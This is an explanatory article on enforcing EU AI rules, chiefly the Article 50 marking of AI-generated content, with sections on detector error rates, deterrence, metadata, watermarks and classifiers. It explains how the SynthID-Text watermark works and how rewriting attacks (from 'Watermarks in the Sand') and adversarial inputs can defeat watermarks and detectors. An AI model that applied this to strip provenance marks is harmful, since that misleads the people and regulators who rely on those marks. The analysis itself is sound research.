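# AI rules whose enforcement depends on a classification nobody can reliably make

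## What it means for a rule to depend on a classification

Many laws on artificial intelligence apply only to certain things, such as images that an AI system made, models that took more than a set amount of computation to train, products built on a particular model, or models able to do something dangerous. A rule's trigger is the fact that must hold before its duty applies. Before anyone can apply the rule, someone has to decide whether a given item meets the trigger, and that decision is the classification. Most triggers in ordinary law, such as driving above a speed limit, cause little trouble because an official with standard equipment can check them. With AI rules, the regulator often cannot reliably establish whether the trigger is met, and sometimes the company that made the system cannot either.

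The European Union's AI Act has a rule for each of the four. For AI-generated content, Article 50, as published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, requires providers, the parties that supply an AI system, to ensure that its synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. For training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations is a "systemic-risk" model. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that such models carry additional duties. The compute rule is based on a capability rule. Under the Act, a model is systemic-risk if its capabilities are on a par with those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on that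 ground.

Model provenance, meaning who made a model and which earlier models it came from, helps decide which regulator is in charge. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can supervise a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company provides both. National authorities supervise most other systems, according to the Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

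### From trigger to sanction

Each of these rules depends on four things: a trigger in the text of the law, a classification of the particular item, evidence for that classification, and a sanction for failing to perform the duty.

Article 50 requires a company that sells an image generator to mark synthetic output, with exceptions for "standard editing" and for changes that do not "substantially alter" what the user put in. The company classifies first, when it decides which of its features need to mark their output. A national market surveillance authority may make its own classification later, perhaps after a complaint about an unmarked picture. It could rely on a mark in the file, the company's technical records or a detector's result. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) treats marking and detection as two parts of one duty, so a provider that marks its images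 but offers no means of reading the marks does not comply. The fine is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market.

The evidence is the weakest part of this chain. An unmarked picture on a social network could have come from a camera, from a compliant generator whose mark somebody later removed, or from a generator that never marked anything. Only the last is a clear breach by a provider, and to punish it the authority must rule out the other two and then work out whose generator it was.

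A rule may also depend on several classifications. Deployers, the parties that use an AI system professionally, must label deepfakes. Someone who regularly earns money from posting deepfakes is a deployer, but someone who posts one in a purely personal capacity is outside the Act. The authority therefore has to decide whether the person is a deployer as well as whether the content is a deepfake.

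### Three ways a classification can fail

A model's training compute is a fact that the company that trained it can work out from its own records, but that an outsider with access only to the finished product cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of checking rules on large-scale AI to identifying which models, code and data a developer used, so that an inspector can run tests on them. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, assume that the regulator has only "black-box" access, meaning it can send a system inputs and look at the outputs, and they conclude that rules about internal properties are then unenforceable. The conclusion does not cover an inspector who has the training logs, although he would have to determine whether the logs are genuine.

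A paragraph copied from a chatbot carries no record of where it came from, unless the chatbot's maker hid a statistical signal in the choice of words. The power to inspect company records does not help much, because the authority does not know whose records to ask for. It has to rely on a detector that estimates from the wording whether a machine wrote the text, and the detector will sometimes be wrong. Tests of AI models have a related weakness. As Singh and colleagues point out, a regulator who judges a model on a finite sample of questions may fail it on one sample and pass it on the next.

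A different difficulty arises with photographs partly edited by AI, because the category has no sharp boundary. Everybody may know exactly what happened to the file and still disagree about what to call it. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) followed a digital photo from the sensor onwards and found no untouched original to compare it with. Most sensors record one colour per pixel, so the camera has to fill in the other two. It then removes noise, corrects for lens defects and sharpens edges, often without the photographer knowing. AI features add further steps to this processing. Some Samsung phones detect the moon and add lunar texture that the camera could not have captured. Google's Best Take replaces a face in a group photo with the same person's face from another shot in the series, so that everyone has their eyes open.

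Since Meding and Sorge wrote, the European Commission has published lists explaining its exceptions. Red-eye removal, sharpening, minor colour adjustment and noise reduction need no mark. Replacing a face does, and so does removing a person or object where this changes the meaning of the picture. Content that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic. These lists settle many cases, but not the hard ones. Best Take looks like face replacement, yet its user could argue that a smile from two seconds earlier changes nothing of substance. The same software operation can erase a stranger from a beach photo or a minister from a photo of a meeting, but only the second obviously alters what the picture conveys. The Commission says that whether an alteration is substantial "requires a case-specific assessment," but a phone maker has to design the feature before any of the cases exist.

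The European Commission also changed its classification while writing the guidelines. Its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, treated AI translations and the colourising of black-and-white pictures as substantive changes that required marking, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. The final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, exempt both. Colourised photographs had not changed in those ten weeks, so no detector, however accurate, could have predicted their legal status.

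Each problem has a different remedy. Access to records helps when a fact is hidden, and a better test helps when the existing ones are unreliable. When a category is vague, somebody with authority has to decide what it covers. A single case can need all three remedies. For example, a lightly edited picture may have lost its mark and been made with software nobody can identify.

### Error rates and base rates

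A test for whether items meet a rule's trigger can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of items not meeting the trigger that it flags anyway, and its false negative rate is the share of items meeting the trigger that it misses. To judge how far to trust a particular flag, a regulator also needs the base rate, which is the share of all items that meet the trigger.

Suppose users publish 10 million posts a day on a platform, and 1% are AI-generated. A detector catches 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human posts. These figures are invented, and the measured error rates of real detectors vary a great deal. The detector flags 90,000 of the 100,000 AI posts and 99,000 of the 9.9 million human posts. So more than half of the 189,000 flags are wrong, even though the detector is right about 99% of human posts. The table repeats the calculation with the same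 detector and other base rates.

| Share of posts that are AI-generated | AI posts flagged | AI posts missed | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 92% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 52% |
| 10% | 900,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9% |

At a base rate of 10%, a flag is fairly good evidence. But the number of people wrongly flagged falls only from 99,000 a day to 90,000, and each of them still has the same grievance. The detector could wrongly flag only about one human post in 2,100 if 19 in 20 flags were to be correct at the 1% base rate while it still caught 90% of AI posts.

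A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The posts flagged by both would then include 81,000 AI posts and only 990 human ones. But assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because an unusually regular prose style that misleads one detector will probably mislead the other. The calculation is also circular, because the regulator needs the base rate to interpret the flags but cannot reliably count AI posts to find it.

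### What errors do to deterrence

Punishing the right people is one purpose of enforcement; discouraging the violation in the first place is another. Let a firm gain g by breaking a rule. The authority punishes violators with probability q and, by mistake, punishes compliers with probability r. The fine is F. A firm that breaks the rule expects to come out with g − qF, and a firm that complies expects −rF. Compliance is the better choice when

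(q − r)F > g.

Enforcement deters violations by making punishment less likely for firms that obey the law than for firms that break it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry on the economics of enforcement, separate these two probabilities. If p is the chance that the authority detects and examines a firm, εA the chance that it then wrongly clears a violator, and εC the chance that it then wrongly punishes a complier, a violator is punished with probability q = p(1 − εA) and a complier with probability r = pεC. The difference is p(1 − εA − εC), so equal increases in either error reduce deterrence by the same amount.

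The usual answer to a low chance of punishment is a higher fine. Polinsky and Shavell give the standard formula for a world without errors, in which the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. The next table applies the condition above to a violation worth €1 million.

| Violators punished (q) | Compliers punished (r) | Fine at which deterrence begins | Expected fine for a firm that complies |
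|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | €11.1 million | €0.11 million |
| 10% | 5% | €20 million | €1 million |
| 10% | 9% | €100 million | €9 million |
| 10% | 10% | no fine is enough | (grows with any fine) |
| 1% | 0% | €100 million | nothing |

For a company with turnover below €500 million, Article 50 allows a fine of at most €15 million, which is enough to deter violations only in the first row. In the third row, doubling that fine to €30 million raises the deterrent from €150,000 to €300,000, still far below the €1 million gain, and raises the expected fine on an innocent firm from €1.35 million to €2.7 million. A fine of €100 million would deter violations, but a firm that obeys the law would then expect to lose nine times what a violator stands to gain, and would do best to leave the market. The last row has the same one-point gap and needs the same fine, but there the gap is small because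 the authority inspects few firms, and it makes no mistakes about those it does inspect. A larger fine can make up for too few inspectors, but not for a test that barely distinguishes guilty from innocent firms, because it raises the expected fines on both in the same proportion.

The condition does not include the base rate. If the platform in the earlier example fined users for every flagged post, q would be 90% and r 1%, and even a modest fine would deter, but 52% of the fines would fall on people who had written their own posts. If the fines then reduced the AI share to 0.1%, the wrongful share would rise to 92%. Courts would probably not accept a flag as sufficient proof when so many flags are wrong, so the authority would have to demand stronger evidence, which lowers r and usually q as well.

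This assumes that firms care only about average outcomes. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, showed that when people dislike risk or losses, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than letting off the guilty. Even a firm that stays may take excessive precautions, as Polinsky and Shavell also describe. A publisher afraid of a detector could label everything as AI-generated, including its reporters' own work, and readers would then learn nothing from the label.

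The argument does not always hold for mistakes about who did something, which can leave the gap between q and r intact. A person wrongly convicted of a robbery that somebody else committed faced that risk whether or not he robbed anyone himself, so the error need not weaken his reason to obey the law. Mistakes in AI classification are mostly about whether the thing happened at all, such as whether a text is synthetic or a model is over the threshold, and these mistakes do narrow the gap.

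Singh and colleagues ask whether a regulator could replace fines with a licensing scheme. A provider pays an entry fee for a licence, and how much it can then earn depends on how its system performs in tests. The scheme works if every non-compliant provider would expect to lose money by entering and every compliant provider would expect to profit. They prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. Many reasonable rules do not meet this condition. Suppose a rule demands more than 75% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 100% and 60%, another scores 60% and 100%, and both fail. A provider that picks one of the two at random for each query scores 80% on both groups and passes without improving either model. The regulator can close this loophole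 only by also turning away some providers that comply. The proof assumes that providers act rationally to maximise expected profit, which is a fair approximation for large companies but less so for others.

### Proxies, and facts a court cannot establish

When nobody can check the property that matters, legislators often use a proxy that somebody can check. Training compute is a proxy for dangerous capability. The arithmetic operations used in training are harmless in themselves, but a developer can count them before the model is finished. Older law also uses proxies. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with punishing it for a spill, and observe that inspecting an oil shipper's tanks may be easier than catching the ship that leaked. Harm can also be easier to detect than the risky act, as when police more easily find a driver who has crashed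 than one who was speeding.

A proxy is over-inclusive when it catches items without the property that matters, and under-inclusive when it misses items that have it. Unlike a detector's errors, these problems can occur even when the proxy is measured perfectly. A regulator could know each model's training compute exactly and still impose duties on a harmless model while missing a dangerous one that was trained more efficiently and fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. The Commission's editing lists are also partly proxies. They replace the hard question of whether an edit changes an image's meaning with easier ones, such as whether the software deleted the background. Deleting a background is on the exempt list, although the background may be essential to the meaning of a photograph taken at a protest.

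Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if a court or other outside authority can establish it with evidence it can obtain. A builder and a client may both know that the work is shoddy, but a clause that depends on "good work" is worth little if neither can prove this to a judge. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, started from the fact that contracts leave gaps because it is impracticable to write down every relevant contingency. They asked how far a built-in procedure for revising the terms could fill those gaps, and found severe limits, because the parties can always discard the contract and negotiate another.

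In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole disputed how much this matters. They argued that parties who can think ahead about their payoffs can still reach the best outcome if they can commit not to renegotiate or if they are risk-averse. The disagreement bears on AI rules because it concerns whether well-designed incentives can bring out facts that a court cannot observe directly.

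A regulator is usually less able to check a classification than either party to such a contract. The builder and the client both saw the work, so each can contradict the other. A company knows how much compute it used to train a model, but the authority does not, so the company's report goes undisputed unless an employee or a supplier speaks up. The author of a post knows whether a chatbot wrote it, but the platform that must label it does not. Even the company may be unsure whether its model has a dangerous capability, because a better test might reveal one that the first test missed.

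## How AI-generated content is detected, and how often detection fails

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a machine made a picture or a paragraph. The generator may have attached a signed record to the file or hidden a watermark in the content. The company that runs the generator may have kept a copy of what it produced. Without any of these, the content may still show statistical traces of its machine origin. Software can look for such traces in any content, but the other three kinds of evidence exist only if the generator's maker arranged for them in advance.

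### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a tamper-evident record of how a file was made, attached to the file. Much of the industry uses an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When an image generator saves a picture, it writes a record that names the tool and lists any edits. It adds a checksum calculated from the picture, then signs the record with the company's secret key. Any program that supports C2PA can then recalculate the checksum and check the signature to determine whether the record is intact, someone has altered the record or the picture, or there is no record.

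The absence of a metadata record is very weak evidence that a file wasn't AI-generated. Converting a file to another format, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and people do these things every day without meaning to hide anything.

An intact record is better evidence, but it does not show that its contents are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid signature shows only whose key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. An attacker can also strip the record from a file and attach an altered one under a new signature.

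An accurate disclosure of AI use can still mislead people. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) gives an example in which someone makes a small edit to a genuine photo with a generative fill tool and attaches credentials that disclose the use of AI. The disclosure can then cast doubt on a picture that is almost entirely real, as Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) explains.

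### Logs and fingerprints

A company can also store everything its system produces. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how a checker can then search the stored text for a match. The search gives a firm answer for a long passage copied word for word, but not for a one-line reply, because many people write the same line independently. A thoroughly rewritten text may no longer match anything. Storing every user's conversations is also a serious privacy problem. And a text of unknown origin could have come from any of dozens of companies, or from a model on somebody's own computer that keeps no log.

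For pictures, a company can store a fingerprint instead of a checksum. A fingerprint is a short code calculated so that near-copies get nearly the same code. Resizing or re-saving a picture changes its checksum completely but its fingerprint only slightly. Because fingerprints don't have to be identical to match, different pictures can match, and an attacker can craft one that matches somebody else's record.

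The Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks. Only 20 gave what they call high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. High confidence required either a valid signed record whose checksums match the content or a watermark that links to such a record stored externally. The researchers would show fingerprint matches only to forensic specialists.

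### Watermarks in pictures, sound and video

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can find. Some image generators embed it while generating the image, and others add it afterward by changing the pixels by amounts too small to see. Removing the metadata doesn't remove the watermark, so it can survive a screenshot.

Detectors can miss AI-generated content that has been heavily altered. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) surveyed the detectors that large technology companies offer and reported that strong compression or heavy filters can defeat Google's SynthID. The EBU also saw SynthID miss a Google AI image photographed from a screen. In July 2026 the news agency Reuters found that Meta's detector failed on some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark survives common edits, though heavy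 cropping may remove it.

In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human-rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator. The detectors also have narrow coverage. OpenAI's, for example, covers only content from OpenAI's tools, even though the company has adopted Google's watermarking technology. A journalist who got negative results from all six detectors still could not rule out the other seven companies' products or models that anyone can download.

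### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

A text watermark relies on choices between words where either would do. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Dathathri and colleagues describe, makes this draw depend on a secret key without changing the model. Google uses it in Gemini. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

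The draw is a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens, four in the published experiments, to produce a number called the seed.
2. From the seed it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each token in each round. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, eight of them if there are three rounds. A likely word can appear several times.
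4. It pairs the candidates at random. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, with ties broken at random, and the final winner becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Played out literally, that would take more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate each round's effect on the probabilities instead. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula. If r is the total probability of all tokens that score 1, a token with probability p and score g leaves the round with probability

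p′ = p(1 + g − r).

Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. If the key scores "grey" 1 and "overcast" 0, the chance of "grey" rises to 64%. With the scores reversed it falls to 16%, and with equal scores it stays at 40%. The four possible pairs of scores are equally likely, so the chance of "grey" averages 40%. Across many sentences the model therefore writes "grey" as often as before, but somebody with the key can tell where "grey" was more likely.

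The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recalculates the scores of the tokens that actually appear and takes their average over all T tokens and m rounds:

Score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ),

where xₜ is the token at position t, rₜ is the seed there, and gₗ is the score for round l. Text written without the key should average about 0.5. A passage of 200 tokens with 30 rounds gives 6,000 scores, and if they behave like independent coin tosses, their average will exceed 0.515 only about 1% of the time. A provider that sets its threshold there gets a false positive rate of about 1%, whatever the writer's style.

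The formula also explains why predictable text carries little signal. The key can influence a match only when the two candidates differ. After one round the winner's expected score is

½ + ¼(1 − Σp²),

where Σp² is the chance that two random draws give the same token. For "grey" and "overcast" this comes to 0.62. If the model is 99% sure of one token and has a single alternative, it is 0.505. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the length, so a passage of such near-certain tokens would need to be almost 600 times as long to give equally strong evidence. Extra rounds help less and less, because each one uses up some of the remaining uncertainty.

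Many tokens in computer code are nearly certain, since a program often fails if one name or bracket is wrong. Anthropic therefore expects less watermarking in code than in most other text, although it can mark arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, so progress in AI may weaken the watermark signal.

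Edits also weaken the watermark. A changed word gets an essentially random score and changes the seeds for the next four tokens. With 30 rounds, a few corrections in a long article spoil several hundred scores and leave tens of thousands intact, but a complete rewrite leaves none intact.

### Tests of SynthID-Text, and claims about Claude

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text, which set off a public dispute. Some users said the watermark would ruin code. Others called it trivial to remove or impossible to escape, sometimes in the same discussion. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested what they could on two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the public version of SynthID-Text.

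The researchers generated three answers to each of 500 questions. The first had a watermark. The second had no watermark but used the same random starting point as the first. The third had no watermark and used a different starting point, which shows how much two ordinary runs differ. The researchers did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples per problem in each condition.

On prose, the watermark made no more difference than a new random starting point. A standard measure of how predictable the text is changed by 0.3% on both models. A language model that compared the answers without being told which were watermarked chose the watermarked ones 50.1% and 51.5% of the time for the two models, where 50% means no preference. On code, 61.8% of Gemma's watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the others. Llama's pass rate showed a small but real drop, from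 63.8% to 60.7%.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 39% of the watermarked prose at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. For code, Nemecek and colleagues report the chance that a random watermarked program scores higher than a random unmarked one, where guessing would give 50%. It was 55% for Gemma and 57% for Llama, compared with 78% and 82% for full-length prose. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those versions apart. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

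A better detector might do somewhat better, since Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average and Google also distributes a trained scorer. Claude's settings may differ as well. This is their main complaint. They sorted the claims about Claude's watermark by what it would take to settle them:

- Anyone could check that the text contains no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, and Anthropic's account held up.
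- Outsiders could not test whether the watermark leaves Claude's quality unchanged, because Anthropic has released no matching outputs with and without it.
- Without the detector, they could not measure how much editing the watermark survives or how often it flags human text that Claude has edited.
- Only an audit of the keys could confirm that the watermark identifies nobody. A company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by seeing which one fits, and no outside test would reveal it.

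Anthropic has since opened its detector, in a private preview, to eligible regulators, journalists, researchers and others, who can now begin to measure how well the watermark survives editing. The detector does not provide the matching outputs or give an auditor access to the keys.

Without that access, it is hard to tell even whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude to write a long number and then pick one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the preceding digits in a consistent way. On Claude Fable 5.1, the average share of one fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed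 in advance.

Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models. One model's variation then rose from 12 points to 47, in the same pattern as Fable's, while the other still showed almost none. An open model with no watermark varied by 59 points in a similar test. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but concludes that only Anthropic's detector can determine whether Fable's responses carry one.

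### Whether a determined person can always remove a watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably damaging quality, while a weak one only has to survive a specified set of changes. The first assumption is that an attacker can judge whether one answer is as good as another. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that lead, in a feasible number of steps, to practically any other good answer.

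Watermarked texts must be a small fraction of all the good answers to a question, because otherwise the detector would often flag text that nobody watermarked. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a watermarked text, and discards those that lower its quality, moves from one good answer to another and will almost certainly end on an unmarked one. The attacker needs neither the watermark's key nor a model as capable as the original. The changes can alter the meaning, since a student who wants an unmarked essay will accept a different one that earns the same grade. In experiments on three text watermarks, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average watermark signal below the usual level of statistical significance, while another model judged the quality only slightly worse.

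Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both of the proof's assumptions and found them doubtful. After hundreds of changes, language models could still tell which of two starting texts every altered text came from, so the texts had not moved nearly far enough from their starting points for the proof to apply. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgments. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% counting only cases where people confirmed that the text had kept its quality.

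These results show that this attack worked poorly with the models of 2025, but they do not refute the theorem. A text can keep recognisable traces of its origin after its watermark has become too faint to detect. Zhang and colleagues also predicted that both assumptions would become easier to meet as models improve, and models have improved a great deal since. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) derives a limit without any assumptions about judges of quality. No scheme can both detect a watermark reliably and avoid false alarms if changes effectively randomise more than half of the bits that encode it.

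Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and people who want unmarked text can use a model that never adds one. Regulators can still use watermarks to catch people who copy and paste, who may well be the majority.

### Classifiers for unmarked content

Forensic classifiers can detect AI-generated content without help from the generator's maker. Developers train them on large collections of human and machine work, and they return a verdict or a probability for any new item. Some text classifiers measure how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies across the text. Others learn their own distinguishing features, which makes a verdict hard to explain to a person accused of using AI.

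Older results are a poor guide to current detectors. A widely cited 2023 study of 14 detectors found them "neither accurate nor reliable." Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were written before 2022 by 99 authors. Three leading AI models wrote the others, either from a simple prompt or by imitating one of those authors after seeing five samples of that author's work.

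| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, simple prompt | AI passages missed, imitating an author | Of these, scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 |

Other tests also found few false accusations. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested Pangram on 1,992 passages from six everyday genres and found error rates of essentially zero on the medium-length and long ones. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle ran 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's release through Pangram, which rated all of them human.

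A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.6%, or one in 165. In the earlier example of a platform where 1% of posts are AI-generated, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one human post in about 2,100. Showing that it meets that limit would require testing it on more than 6,000 human texts with no errors. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy, which might be enough, but a test of 495 passages is too small to confirm it.

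Detectors miss AI text much more often when somebody is trying to fool them. In June 2026 an Indicator journalist noticed that Pangram misjudged AI text that rhymed or repeated itself. A set of 588 samples built around this weakness passed as human 86% of the time, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. Ordinary AI text rarely rhymes, so this figure is a poor guide to how often Pangram misses it, and the tester was "relatively impressed" by Pangram's overall performance. The test does show that a published average can become unreliable once people know where a detector is weak. Indicator also found that small changes to the word order of short passages could reverse a verdict.

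Image classifiers also have to keep up with new generators. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that when The New York Times tested a range of them, many quickly spotted a simple fake but struggled with more complex images. ChatGPT failed to recognise a picture it had made moments earlier. Several of the companies behind the tools said they would soon release better versions. A regulator that relied on such a tool would have to keep retesting it, because both detectors and generators change within months.

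### Other languages

Text classifiers do badly in languages missing from their training data, and some studies found that they wrongly flagged non-native writers of English more often than native writers. A watermark detector should be fairer, because it looks for a pattern set by a key rather than a writing style. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages. But *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which translating watermarked text reduced detection to near chance.

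Researchers reviewed seven widely used sets of watermark tests for text, images, audio and video, and only one reported results by language or population group. That one, for audio, covered 25 languages and found differences. After some kinds of distortion, detectors wrongly found a watermark in unmarked recordings of women more often than in those of men. The researchers knew of no published study that had looked for such differences in image watermarks.

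### Text that a person and a model both wrote

Each item discussed so far was either AI-generated or not, so the detector's answer was either right or wrong. Much real writing doesn't fit either label, because people draft a letter and ask a chatbot to tidy it, or rework a chatbot's draft.

If a model chose only a tenth of the tokens in a text, the average watermark score rises above 0.5 by about a tenth as much as it would if the model had chosen them all, and the text must be about 100 times as long to be detected with equal confidence. Light proofreading by a model therefore usually leaves no detectable watermark. Heavy editing does leave one, and Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this."

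Classifiers have similar trouble. Lucky Atamhenwan gave the detector Turnitin 81 essays, some human, some machine-written and some mixed. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* that Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays but struggled with those that were partly AI-written. A "mixed" verdict can also be wrong. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram gave that verdict to 12 passages that a model had written entirely.

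*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* estimates how much of a text carries a watermark, rather than only whether it carries one. This is more informative, but it doesn't measure how much of the work the model did. If a journalist writes an article in Polish and Claude translates it, the whole text carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, although the European Commission's guidelines exempt AI translations from marking. A student who takes the entire argument of an essay from a chatbot but writes it up in her own words produces a text with no watermark.

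The ambiguity affects some writers more than others. *Who Gets Flagged?* describes research in which native and non-native English speakers wrote essays under the same rules, which allowed them to use AI for grammar. The AI changed more of the non-native speakers' sentences, so their essays carried a stronger watermark and crossed the usual detection thresholds more often. A model had in fact chosen many of the words in the flagged essays, but the writers had used it only as the rules allowed.

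## Labelling laws and who must decide what is AI-generated

No outsider can reliably tell whether an arbitrary picture or paragraph came from a machine, so labelling laws place many of their duties on people who already know. The company that runs a generator knows that its output is synthetic, and the person who publishes it usually knows too. A social media platform that receives the file from a stranger doesn't know, but it controls what the audience sees beside it. The EU's AI Act places its labelling duties on companies that supply generators and on professionals who use them, while China also places duties on platforms. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues note in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) that California also has a law on marking and disclosure.

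### Marks and labels in the EU

Article 50 requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on nearly everything their systems generate, and deployers to put a label that people can see or hear on deepfakes and some published text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, because people would need special software to detect it. An agency that uses an image generator to put a celebrity into an advertisement therefore has to label the picture even if it already contains a hidden watermark. The client that ordered the advertisement has no such duty unless it helped decide whether and how the agency would use AI.

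Marking at the source avoids most of the detection problem, because the generator's software marks each output as it produces it and never has to work out where a finished picture came from. The remaining hard cases involve edits. The Commission also excluded several kinds of output from the marking duty, including single words, small icons, messages that only machines read, and source code and its comments. It excluded code on the grounds that computers execute it. The exclusion also happens to spare providers a duty they could hardly perform, since text watermarks are so weak in code.

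Some content can reach the public with no mark or label and no obvious breach of Article 50. A developer who releases an open-source model that is not a complete AI system has no duty to mark what other people generate with it. A private person who makes a deepfake with such a model and posts it in a personal capacity has no duty to label it. The draft guidelines were less clear on this point, and Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the labelling duty as possibly covering individuals whose deepfakes dealt with matters of public interest. A platform that only displays other people's content isn't a deployer either. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels but cannot fine them under the AI Act for removing them.

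An older law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. The law lists prominent marking of realistic fakes as one way to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that this is an expectation, not a direct obligation, and that no guidance specifies how a platform should handle mislabelling. One advantage for enforcement is that the provision covers convincing fakes made with any tool, so a platform has to establish that a video is fake but not that AI made it.

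Whether content needs a mark or label also depends on dates. Pictures, sound and video generated before 2 August 2026 need neither. Text generated before that date needs a label if the deployer publishes it afterwards. Providers of existing systems had until 2 December to start marking. An authority that finds an unmarked picture in January 2027 therefore has to establish when it was generated and with which system, but the time stamp that would show the date is part of the missing metadata.

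### What the Code of Practice requires of providers

Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June, sets out measures for meeting those requirements. Signing is voluntary. Authorities will check signatories mainly against the Code, while other companies must find their own way to show that they comply and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, so using it is the easiest way to demonstrate compliance.

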